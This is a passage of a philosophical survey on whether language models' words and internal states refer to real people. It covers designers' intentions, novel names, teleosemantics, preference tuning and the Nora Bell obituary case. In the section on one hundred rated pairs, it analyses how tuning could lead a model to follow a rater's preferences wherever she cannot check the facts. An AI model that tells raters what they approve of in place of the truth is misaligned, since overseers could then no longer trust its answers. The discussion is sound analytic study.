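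Wheeler does not think that ChatGPT's uses of names trace back to people in this way, and he rejects Koch's claim that training continues the causal chains in the text. He thinks the training texts supply only data about sequences of words, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant was saying. But ChatGPT's makers designed it to answer questions with true sentences, and Wheeler thinks that is enough to make its sentences true or false. He compares it to a thermostat, which has no intentions but displays a truth when it displays the temperature, because its makers designed it to do that. He thinks an exact duplicate of the model that came together by accident would produce the same sentences, but none of them would be true.

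This proposal handles Battle's case rather well. A search engine's designers presumably want its summaries to be about the person the user is looking for. If their intention determines whom the summary is about, the sentence about prison was a false statement about the professor, and the system malfunctioned.

The proposal is weaker on how names work inside the model. Wheeler says that ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions, which revives the problem that a description can be false of the person named and fit someone else, as Luke's belief about Peano fitted Gödel. His evidence comes partly from asking ChatGPT how it works. He acknowledges that its answers aren't introspection, and one that he prints describes a model as preserving "the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers", which seems closer to Koch's view than to his own.

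Lederman and Mahowald raise a more general objection to relying on designers' intentions. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's outputs had meaning when the other team's model produced identical ones.

### When a model makes up a name

In the examples so far, people used each name before the model did. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the invented name without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Very probably no one had called him that before, in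 which case the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

Lederman and Mahowald also propose a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so nobody could have referred to them earlier. They call this the novel reference problem. It is a problem for the view that models only pass on what people have already said, and it also affects the view that introducing a name takes an intention.

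Lederman and Mahowald also consider whether the intentions of someone other than the designers might make the name refer. They argue that the people who judge a model's responses during preference tuning can't be essential, because a model without that training could probably do the task well enough. The person who writes the prompt might intend the new name to stand for whoever the facts describe. But if a program happened to generate the same prompt at random, the name in the reply would still seem to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald regard readers' intentions as the most promising option, despite the problem about writing in the sand.

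Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model itself intended the name to stand for Robespierre. They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. An apple's desire to reach the ground would be a bad explanation of its fall, because gravity predicts far more, but saying that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains the text it wrote and helps to predict its answers to further questions. For anyone who takes interpretationism seriously, novel reference is therefore evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald don't present it as proof, and they note that one can avoid the conclusion by denying that the invented names refer.

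The strength of this evidence depends on when the model settled on Robespierre. One could stop the model after its first sentence about Marion Starlight and let it continue from there a hundred times. If some continuations described Robespierre and others Danton, the model had not picked a particular person at the start, and the name came to fit one man only as the facts accumulated. If nearly all of them described Robespierre, it would be more reasonable to say that the model had already picked him. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if "Robespierre" appears there, the invented name is visibly linked to a name that people already used.

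Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the reader supplies Robespierre, just as she supplies the flying animal when she reads "bat". But players of the game have to guess who Marion Starlight is, and they can guess wrong. If a player guesses Danton and the model goes on to describe Robespierre's life, it is natural to say that the player misunderstood the earlier sentences, whereas on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view there was nothing to misunderstand.

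### "You"

Pepp describes a conception of reference on which a convention determines what "I" refers to, whatever the history of the particular use. The rule for "you" is that it stands for the person addressed, and a model could already inherit that rule. A thin intention to follow the community's usage would give the model nothing more, so something would still have to determine who that person is.

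In Wheeler's example, the bank's records determine whom "you" refers to. One message tells Samuel that "you" have the chance to shop for a new car, and if the son opens a message meant for his father, "you" still refers to the father. A chatbot often has no such record of whom a reply is for. If a woman leaves her desk and a colleague carries on the conversation, the next "you" seems to refer to the colleague, though nothing in the model may reflect the change.

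The word "you" doesn't always refer to whoever is reading it. When a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord, "you" in the draft is the landlord, although only she can see it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain this easily, because the tenant adopts the words as her own when she sends the letter, and her intention then determines whom they address. But if she tells the chatbot that someone is trying to break down her door, it may reply, "Are you safe?" Nobody adopts that question as their own, so on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account it addresses no one, and she only pretends that it addresses her.

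Most users would find that hard to believe, and they could point to Izzy, the man in the sensory deprivation chamber. When he sends the message "Get me out of here!", he addresses whoever is at the other end without knowing anything about them. Addressing someone therefore requires very little knowledge, but it does seem to require directing the words at somebody. The demand for an intention is most plausible here.

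Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that an implicit intention would be enough for reference. The chatbot would need an internal state that stood for the woman at her desk and led it to ask whether she was safe. What she typed affects the model's internal states, and those states affect the reply. But a state can respond to her sentences without standing for her. Appealing to an intention can't settle whether the state stands for her, because an intention to address her must already be about her.

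## The case that training gives internal states the function of tracking people

An intention to address a user must already be about her, so it can't explain how any state comes to be about her. Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain how a state could come to be about something without relying on another state that already is. They appeal to what caused the state and why a process of selection kept it, neither of which involves meaning. If they are right, a model can have states that are about people even if it has no intentions. They posted the argument as a preprint in 2023, revised it in 2025, and published the final version in February 2026.

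### Five senses of "grounding"

The vector grounding problem is whether a model's vectors are about anything outside language, regardless of how people interpret them. It descends from Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish at least five connections that researchers call "grounding".

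| Sense | What it connects | Example with "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The model's state for "human" and living people |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and representations from the senses or from movement | "Human" and a stored image of a face |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Human" and "mortal" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | A user and a chatbot agree whether "human" covers embryos |
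| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Human" and an encyclopaedia entry |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which leaves open what makes the second one about anything. An encyclopaedia entry, for example, is more text, and a stored image of a face still needs something to make it an image of that face. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words. Rhee accepts most of this but warns against treating relational grounding as a side issue. A language model draws on people's dealings with the world only through relations among words.

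Harnad's own solution was to ground words in sensorimotor abilities. In *Vector Grounding?*, his reply to the first version of the paper, Harnad (2023) says that grounding a word means being able to recognise and handle the things it stands for. He estimates that someone with about 1,000 words grounded in this way could learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions, but those first words can't be learned from definitions. On his account, a blind woman can learn about colour from sighted people because she already has words grounded in her own experience.

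Harnad asks what it takes for words to mean something to the one who uses them, and this is a plausible answer to that question. But a cell in the visual cortex can represent an edge even though edges mean nothing to the cell. His point that definitions can't be circular all the way down applies to any theory, and for a model the circle ends with the writers of its training text, who had met people.

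### Carrying information about people

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Text carries information about people in the same sense, because people's actions caused others to write what they wrote. Even word order can carry some of this information, as when "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore regard the causal condition as the easier one for a model to meet. Most people know of enriched uranium only from teachers, books and the news, but their thoughts still refer to it. A model is connected to uranium through the same chain of testimony, though unlike people it depends on testimony for everything. Text about Holmes, by contrast, carries plenty of information about what Conan Doyle wrote but none about a real detective.

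Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023) answers the 2025 revision, despite the date on the journal issue. He objects that a state can have a thing among its distant causes without being coupled to it. A frog's detector fires while a fly crosses its view and stops when the fly has gone, whereas a model's states don't change when the world does. He imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon shifts because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air.

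A model's information can be out of date and still be about a real person. If a politician dies the day after developers finish collecting the training text, the model may go on describing her as alive, and it will be wrong about her. People have no ongoing contact with the dead either, but they can still talk about dead people such as Peano.

The causal condition is too easy to meet because every effect carries information about all its causes. A state that handles text about humans also carries information about editors, keyboards and the web pages that developers chose to collect, so a further condition must single out the humans.

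### What selection adds

A representation can be wrong, unlike a natural sign such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't be mistaken about it. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge that isn't there. Calling this a mistake assumes that the cells are supposed to respond to edges. Teleosemantics explains what something is supposed to do by its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals with hearts alive, which is why hearts exist now. Similarly, a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made an error, because its ancestors' detectors were selected for responding to flies.

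On this theory, a state has the function of carrying information about people if it exists because carrying that information helped the system that had it. The system must also use the information. Both evolution and learning produce such functions. Training strengthens whatever in the model helped and weakens the rest.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of an industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour, and he asks how language models differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the two may not differ in this respect. On their view, representing something doesn't require a mind or understanding, so a thermostat might represent the temperature.

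The harder part is to show that training selects a model's states for tracking people and not only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions. These are whatever the model achieves by predicting tokens, much as a heart circulates blood by contracting. If prediction were the only function, a model that completed "humans use only" with "ten per cent of their brains" would have succeeded whenever the text continued that way. It would have failed by saying something false only if it also had a function that depends on what human brains are like, known in the theory as a world-involving function.

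### Preference tuning on statements about people

Coelho Mollo and Millière see preference tuning as the clearest source of such functions. In their toy case, developers start with a model that already follows instructions. Judges compare pairs of its responses and choose between them based only on which has more truth and less falsehood. The developers then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen responses more probable and the rejected ones less so.

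For a prompt x with a preferred response A and a rejected response B, DPO adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(A|x) ÷ π₀(A|x) ) − log( π(B|x) ÷ π₀(B|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model now gives a response, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy made before tuning. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A larger constant β keeps the model closer to the copy, because a smaller shift is enough to make the loss low.

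Suppose the prompt asks who proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The judge prefers "Gödel" to "Peano", but the model initially gives "Gödel" a probability of 0.2 and "Peano" 0.4. Both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If tuning reverses the two probabilities, the ratios become 2 and ½, and the bracket becomes log 4. With β at 0.5, σ gives ⅔ and the loss falls to about 0.41.

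The facts affect the loss only through the judge, who decided which response would count as A. The formula itself has no term for Gödel or the history of logic. But because the judge went by the facts, parameter changes that lower the loss over many pairs tend to make the model's output fit the facts better. Making "Gödel" more likely in every answer wouldn't lower the loss over many pairs, since the right answer to other questions is "Peano". Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that tuning selects internal states for carrying information about the world.

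The same procedure can use statements about all four test words.

| Word | Question | Preferred response | Rejected response | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Peano" | Who proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete? | Gödel | Peano | What the two men did |
| "Holmes" | Where is Sherlock Holmes buried? | Nowhere, because he is fictional | In London | That no such man lived |
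| "Human" | How much of their brains do humans use? | Nearly all | Ten per cent | What human brains do |
| "You" | I'm allergic to peanuts. Can I eat satay sauce? | You should avoid it, since it usually contains peanuts | Yes, you can | What peanuts would do to the user |

Training on the pair about Holmes rewards a state that distinguishes invented people from real ones, a difference that the relations among words didn't fully explain. In the pair about brains, the facts conflict with a common pattern of words, so training would penalize a state that followed the pattern.

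Judges are very unlikely to have compared responses about everyone a model can name, and they certainly haven't compared any about a user who first logs in tomorrow. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which tuning has emphasised accuracy. A defender could extend it by arguing that tuning selects general mechanisms, such as one for retrieving facts about a named person or one for keeping track of whoever is typing. Cells in the visual cortex represent an edge that no animal has seen before, because evolution selected the mechanism and not each response. A state about tomorrow's user could likewise get its function from the mechanism that produces it. This would explain how "you" can refer to someone who appears nowhere in the training text, without requiring an intention to address her. The argument depends on models having such a mechanism, which experiments on their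 internal states could test.

The model also does not have to be accurate. If tuning selected the relevant states for carrying information about people like Peano, a tuned model that invents a marriage for him has made an error about him, as the frog made an error about flies.

### What honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness require

Developers usually tune chatbots for more than accuracy. They commonly aim for responses that are helpful, harmless and honest. Coelho Mollo and Millière think all three norms depend on what the world is like. However, the norms depend on different facts about people.

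In the strict sense, an honest speaker says what she believes, even if she is wrong. If developers tuned only for honesty in this sense, they would select for a match between a model's output and its own internal states, which involves nobody else. The norm also includes factual accuracy, and to be accurate about people, a model has to track who did what and who is real. But people are only one of many topics, and a model can be accurate about granite without tracking them at all.

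Helpfulness always involves at least one person, the user. When a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, the best letter is the one that gets the boiler repaired. To write it, a model would have to track what she wants, including things she hasn't mentioned, and how landlords tend to react. But during tuning, the judge compares two letters without ever learning what happened to the boiler, so tuning selects for the letter the judge expects to work. That expectation depends on how landlords behave, but less directly than an answer about Gödel depends on what Gödel did.

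The best case for a state that covers people in general probably comes from training for harmlessness. A response can hurt somebody who is neither the user nor mentioned in the conversation, such as whoever drinks from a poisoned well. To avoid this, a model must track what people in general are vulnerable to, including people no one has written about. It must also separate living people from fictional characters, because a request to poison Holmes in a story differs from a request to poison a neighbour. A state that only responded to the word "kill" would fail, because a helpful model must explain how to kill a stuck process on a computer. When developers tune for both harmlessness and helpfulness, they favour states that respond to whether someone could get hurt. Here too, the judge only reads the responses and has to imagine the harm.

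### Whether fine-tuning is too marginal to matter

Grindrod, responding to the 2023 preprint, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content. Fine-tuning is not why language models are impressive. GPT-3 beat earlier fine-tuned models on many tasks without being fine-tuned itself, and this sort of performance made people ask whether models mean anything.

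Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he has confused how impressive a system's output is with whether its states are about anything, and that the two can vary independently. Simple animals have states that are about things, and a complicated system could produce impressive output without having any such states. A small amount of training could therefore change what counts as success for a model while hardly changing what the model can do.

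The reply is sound, but it doesn't show which states fine-tuning has selected. Pre-training builds most of a model's internal states, and DPO is designed to keep the model close to how it behaved before. An existing state could still gain a new function during tuning. Feathers probably helped to keep animals warm before any animal flew with them, and they acquired a second function because later selection kept them for flight. But a state that tuning left unchanged, and would have left unchanged whatever the judges preferred, gains no function from their judgments. To find out which states gained one, researchers would have to compare a model before and after tuning and also test what happens when the judges' preferences are different.

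The result is still odd, because a model might write "Peano was an Italian mathematician" both before and after tuning, and only the second sentence would come from states that tuning had connected to Peano. This is less odd if the word and the state get their reference in different ways. The word "Peano" could refer to him in both sentences because of how people have used it, while the state behind it came to be about him only through selection. Grindrod looks for functions in the language, not in the model's states. He applies several theories, including one by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which a word has the function that explains why speakers and hearers keep using it.

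### What next-token prediction could select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can give some states a world-involving function. There are many ways to describe each situation, and a model needs fewer parameters to represent the situation and work out the descriptions from it than to memorise every description.

Family relations show how much capacity a model can save by representing facts about people instead of storing sentences. In a family tree of 100 people, there are 9,900 statements of how one person is related to another, counting each direction separately. If each statement has 20 common phrasings, that makes 198,000 sentences. All of them follow from at most 200 facts about who is whose parent, together with each person's sex, any marriages and the rules for words like "aunt". A model with limited capacity would therefore predict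 the sentences better if it represented the family.

Learning to predict text is equivalent to learning to compress it. A token to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token predicted with probability ½ takes one bit and a token predicted with probability ⅛ takes three. In pre-training, developers minimise the average of this quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm. The best way to compress text about a structured subject is often to represent whatever produced the structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. They expect this argument to work only in limited domains, because most text follows no rules as strict as those of a game.

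Grindrod thinks even this is too much, because a model could learn to predict and write text in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions stood for nothing. Success at prediction therefore doesn't require a connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that expressions in our text do stand for things, and that the history of the actual text matters. But fiction is a problem for them. The families in *War and Peace* are as consistent as real ones, and representing them saves a model just as many parameters. Pre-training would reward an internal state for a fictional person exactly as it rewards one for a real person. Unlike tuning for accuracy, it doesn't penalise a model for continuing a story as if the people in it had lived.

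Finally, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model can acquire a world-involving task from its prompt. If a user gives several colour words with their numerical codes and then a new word, the model has to work out the task from the examples, and the right answer depends on what colour the new word stands for. They think such prompts select patterns of activation on the spot, without changing any parameters. This could matter for "you", since a user can state facts about herself and correct the replies. But a pattern gets a function by being kept because it worked, and a model usually gets through a prompt before there is any feedback on its answer. A correction in a later message is closer to selection, although it too leaves the parameters unchanged.

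### Identical models with different histories

If functions come from history, two identical models can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match a trained chatbot's exactly. They call it Swamp LLM, after a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact copy of a man. Swamp LLM would give the same answers about Peano as the chatbot, but on their view its states would represent nobody. No text caused those states and no process selected them, so nothing makes one answer a success and another a failure. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this.

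In a second story, called lucky pre-training, a model goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with the same parameters as a model that also went through preference tuning. This model does have a training history, so its states can represent whatever pre-training selected them to represent. But the states that get their content from preference tuning in the other model have no content in this one.

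If we accept Putnam's Twin Earth case, we already accept that identical parameters can refer to different things. It is harder to accept that a company could run the swamp model as a chatbot for years, with millions of satisfied customers, without its states ever coming to be about anyone. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids this conclusion by proposing that a system's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it for, not from its training. On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, and its parts have the functions that contribute to that, even if nobody knows how they work. Similarly, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist fracture, and the minerals had that function even though the Romans didn't know about them.

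The proposal suits researchers who study the inside of a model, since they usually want to explain how it does its present job, whatever its developers once rewarded. It also lets the swamp model make mistakes as soon as somebody relies on it. But it faces Lederman and Mahowald's objection to relying on designers' intentions, since identical models would differ in content if their designers wanted different things from them. It is also unclear whether the swamp model's states carry information about Peano, since they match the facts about him only by chance.

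### Why images and bodies don't settle it

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model can do without them because text can supply the information and tuning can supply the function. They are insufficient because neither provides the right history of selection, so on their view, giving the octopus a camera would not be enough to ground its words.

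CLIP is a model trained to match captions with photographs. This training connects the word "man" with pictures of men, which is a kind of sensorimotor grounding, but it rewards only correct matches. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that such training gives CLIP's states a world-involving function. They may be too strict. Othello-GPT also had a narrow task, and they credit it with states about the board because representing the board was the efficient way to do that task. Representing people might likewise be an efficient way to match captions with photographs of people.

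The robot system SayCan uses a language model to break a spoken instruction into simple actions, but the model learns nothing from how those actions turn out. If the robot kept holding out a cup to somebody who had left the room, the language model would not change, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. By contrast, newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which Coelho Mollo and Millière mention, are trained on images, language and movement together, and this training keeps states partly because they help an action succeed. If developers trained such a robot on whether people took the cup, they would be selecting states for tracking people the robot had met.

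### Whether the connection belongs to the raters

Cojocariu accepts that preference tuning is a kind of selection, but asks what it selects for. A frog's detector is tested against the world, because a frog whose detector misfires goes hungry. A model's text is tested against the beliefs of a rater, who then records a preference. Unlike the model, the rater has met people, but she gives it only a signal that one text was better than another. He concludes that the model's connection to the world is derived from the rater's and is never its own.

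His objection combines several differences between frogs and models. A frog has its own stake in getting things right, and no one else sets the standard. A sniffer dog gains nothing from explosives except its handler's reward, and the handler sets the standard, yet the dog's states still track explosives. So a state can be about something even when someone else sets the standard. The dog can smell the explosives, whereas a model has only text. But people who have only read about uranium can think about it, so a state can also be about something without direct contact.

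Cojocariu can reply that no animal is in both situations at once for everything it represents, and a model is. A child who learns the word "cat" has usually met cats already, and what she later learns from books rests on encounters like these. This is the most serious version of his objection, and examples taken one at a time can't answer it. But it needs a further argument that two features rule out reference together when neither does so alone. He shows that a model is always connected to people through other people, which Coelho Mollo and Millière had already granted. They deny that a state needs people to interpret it just because it depended on people to get its content.

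The rater's position in the chain does create a different problem. If she believes the myth about brains, tuning will favour the myth, and it may not be clear whether tuning selected the state for tracking humans or for tracking what she approves of. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, thinks that models represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers construct, and don't directly represent the world. Fine-tuning would then be important because it teaches a model what is appropriate to write about people, which is the opposite of Coelho Mollo and Millière's reason.

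### Grounding without corrective control

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a model's mistakes about people can be corrected. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) accepts that a model's states can have content and asks what happens when they are wrong. Suppose a woman divorces after a model's training has ended, and a chatbot built on the model describes her as married. The description is about her, but the chatbot has no way of learning that she divorced. Izzy, in his sensory deprivation chamber, has a milder form of this problem, since he can refer to people but learns of changes in their lives only through his screen.

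Reynolds calls what is missing corrective control. It belongs to a whole arrangement, which includes the model and any records, tools and people that can affect its output. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the related question of which part has the content when a system combines a model with memory and tools. For Reynolds, an arrangement has corrective control only if information about the divorce can reach it and it can detect the conflict with its earlier output. The check must not repeat the original error, and the conflict must be specific enough to show what needs changing. The output must then improve, and all these steps must work along one connected path. If a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted but everybody ignores the report, the arrangement lacks corrective control.

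Training can pass on the effects of earlier corrections. Historians have corrected one another about Peano for decades, and a model inherits some of the results. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. Live answerability, by contrast, requires a way for new errors to be corrected. A chatbot that searches the web before replying has one, at least for facts that somebody has published. A user can also correct a chatbot that says a divorced woman is married. But if the system keeps no memory between sessions, the correction lasts only for that conversation, and the chatbot may repeat the error to the next user.

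Reynolds also distinguishes two forms of post-training by the source of the reward. If the reward comes from an independent check, such as a proof checker or a program's tests, training corrects the model against the subject matter itself, as far as the check covers it. A rater's approval does this only when the rater has consulted something that depends on the facts. Much of what matters about people, such as whether advice was good for the person who asked for it, has no automatic check.

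Reynolds proposes an experiment with medical questions but has so far tested only the analysis, on simulated data. Some questions would have answers in published guidelines, and others would depend on a measurement of a particular patient. Access to records should help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool mainly with the patient questions. If records alone helped equally with both, that would count against his claim that knowing what people have written about patients and checking the patient herself are separate routes to a correct answer.

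## People, text or raters' approval: what the concept tracks

Whether a model has made a mistake about a person depends on what the state behind its sentence represents. Suppose a local newspaper confuses two women and prints an obituary of Nora Bell, a retired teacher who is still alive. Other websites copy it, developers train a chatbot on the copies, and the chatbot writes that Nora Bell died in 2019. That sentence is false if the state behind it represents Bell, but correct if the state represents what people have written about her, because they did write that she died.

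In Rhee's general account, people and events shape human practices, those practices shape language, language shapes the training data, and training turns the data into parameters. Preference tuning adds a rater to this path. A state in the model might represent any link on the path.

| What the state represents | Is "Nora Bell died in 2019" correct? |
|---|---|
| Bell herself | No, because she is alive |
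| What the obituary's author believed | Yes |
| The text of the obituary and its copies | Yes |
| What a rater would approve | Yes, if the rater has read the obituary and believes it |

The state for "human" formed by the same kind of path as the state for Bell, but starting from billions of people instead of one. Bell's case is easier to reason about because it involves only one woman. If a state formed from sentences about her refers only to those sentences, it is hard to see how a general state formed from millions of such sentences could refer to anything more.

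### The frog and the fly

When a fly crosses a frog's view, light from the fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina. The pattern makes certain cells fire, and the frog shoots out its tongue. The cells carry information about the fly only by carrying information about the pattern. So if evolution favoured frogs whose cells respond to flies, it also favoured frogs whose cells respond to that pattern. The distality problem is how to determine which cause in such a chain, near or distant, the cells represent.

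A related problem concerns the object at the far end of the path. The thing in front of the frog is at once a fly, a meal and a small dark moving speck. A frog that snaps at a bit of dirt has made an error if its cells represent flies, but not if they represent small dark moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* treats this as a separate problem. A language model faces both problems. Its state might represent Bell or only text, and if it represents Bell, it might represent her as a living person or as something else.

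Fred Dretske proposed that a creature's internal state represents a distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, because there is then no fixed list of nearer signals that the state could represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is finite because learning stops when the creature dies.

Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at whatever uses it. The frog's feeding system did its job only when there was food where the tongue landed, so on her theory the cells represent food, not the light or retinal patterns, which couldn't feed the frog. But frogs also needed light and retinal patterns to catch food, so critics doubt that her theory excludes them.

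Karen Neander argues that the cells in the frog's visual system represent the thing outside, because the system responds to the retinal pattern as a means of responding to that thing, and not the other way round. But she thinks they represent it as something small, dark and moving, because the visual system can't detect whether a thing is nutritious.

Peter Schulte also requires that a constancy mechanism produce the state. Such a mechanism keeps a perception stable while the signals change. A door, for example, still looks rectangular from every angle. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* replies that the core of his account is a stricter version of Dretske's proposal, and that Schulte gives no argument for making it stricter. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing account settles what the frog represents, and offers a new one.

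Perhaps nothing settles which of these the concept tracks. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in that, and David Papineau accepts it for animals without separate beliefs and desires. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and set the worry aside in a footnote, because they take theories of content to be scientific explanations that don't need to answer metaphysical puzzles about determinacy. That is reasonable for frogs, since biologists can explain how a frog catches flies without deciding whether it represents flies or specks. But it is less reasonable for the model's concept of Bell, because whether the model has misrepresented her depends entirely on what the concept tracks.

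### What pre-training rewards

Pre-training scores a model on how well it predicts the next token. When the model reaches "Nora Bell, a much-loved teacher, has" in the obituary, the right answer is "died", even though she is alive. If a model had somehow worked out that she was alive, and so gave "died" a probability of one eighth instead of one half, its loss on that token would be two bits higher.

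The frog responds to flies by responding to retinal patterns, and eating flies kept its ancestors alive. A model in pre-training responds to people by responding to text, but it is trained to predict the text itself. Neander's comparison of means and ends therefore gives no clear result for the model. The causal order suggests that the concept tracks Bell, because the model can respond to her only by responding to text about her. But the order of reward suggests that it tracks the text, because training keeps whatever information the model has about Bell only as a means of predicting what people wrote.

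On Millikan's approach, the first thing that uses the state is the rest of the network, which turns it into a prediction. That prediction can succeed even though Bell is alive. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory of this kind to an algorithm that produces word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Mallory concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. He thinks they are also what Millikan called "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe and direct at once. Millikan's example is a beaver's tail splash, which both warns of danger and sends other beavers diving. An embedding similarly describes where a word occurs and directs the network's guesses about neighbouring words. On this view, the embedding for "Bell" may correctly describe a name that often appears near "died", and the embedding for "human" describes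 the words that tend to appear near "human".

Mallory's conclusion seems right for the system he has in mind. An earlier talk of the same title, announced by Umeå University, concentrated on Word2Vec, a 2013 program that gives every word a single vector. It has no fine-tuning and no attention heads, the parts of a modern network that let words in a passage affect one another. A modern model has a way to keep track of a particular Nora Bell through a paragraph, which Word2Vec lacks, so it might have states that represent more than an embedding can.

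*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* extends the negative conclusion to large models. It argues that pre-trained states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and annotations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes the opposite view, that patterns of activity inside a model refer to objects in the world and can be true or false of them. Part of its evidence comes from probes. But if a probe recovers "dead" for Bell, the result matches the obituary and is false of Bell, so a successful probe doesn't show whether the state represents the obituary or Bell.

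A better test is whether the state stays the same when the wording changes. Suppose the same internal state becomes active for "passed away", "the late Nora Bell", "her widower" and the equivalent phrases in Polish. Schulte's condition would then apply to some extent, because the state stays constant while the signals vary. The state would be tracking what the writers meant, which is one step further back along the path than their words, but everyone who copied the obituary meant the same false thing.

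For a model's concept of Bell to track Bell rather than what people write about Bell, the model would have to treat some writers as more reliable than others. There is some evidence that training can produce this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, marked some documents with a tag that went with useful information and others with a tag that did not. When they later trained the model on new documents, it learned more from those with the first tag, without being told what the tags meant. A model like this might rely on a recent interview with Bell rather than twenty copies of an obituary. Developers also do some of this sorting before training. Ruyant notes that they remove duplicated paragraphs and filter out texts that do not resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia.

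If a model answered that Bell was alive when most of its text implied that she was dead, it would be odd to insist that its state represented only the text. Saying that the state represented what reliable texts contain would still bring in the people those texts are about, because a reliable text is one that tends to fit the facts.

Cojocariu argues that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. He is right that no single answer about Bell could do so. But besides asking questions, an experimenter can plant conflicting documents in the training data, vary how reliable each source has been, and look at which internal states change.

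### One hundred rated pairs

Tuning adds the influence of raters, who choose between responses. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument assumes that they choose on truth alone, but actual raters can be hurried, flattered or misinformed. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of responses, each with one true and one false. She prefers the true response in 90 pairs and the false one in the other 10, including a pair about Bell's death.

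| | Pairs | A state that follows the facts favours | A state that follows the rater favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers the true response | 90 | The preferred response | The preferred response |
| Rater prefers the false response | 10 | The rejected response | The preferred response |
| Agreement with the rater | | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Training on the 90 pairs rewards truth and approval equally, so those pairs can't show which of the two it selects for. Only the other 10 pairs distinguish between them, and they reward approval over truth.

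How much those 10 matter depends on whether the rater's errors have a pattern. If she clicked the wrong button at random, a model can't learn anything useful from them and will do best on new pairs by following the facts. If she always prefers confident answers, or answers that agree with her, a model can learn that, and would do best by following the facts where she can check them and her preferences where she can't. This requires a state that tracks the facts as well as one that tracks the rater, so even strong selection for approval may leave states about people in place.

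Approval also comes after the response, which makes it closer to the frog's being fed than to the retinal pattern. It doesn't link Bell to the model's state as that pattern links the fly to the frog's cells. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why this matters. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red. This happens to keep them safe from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.

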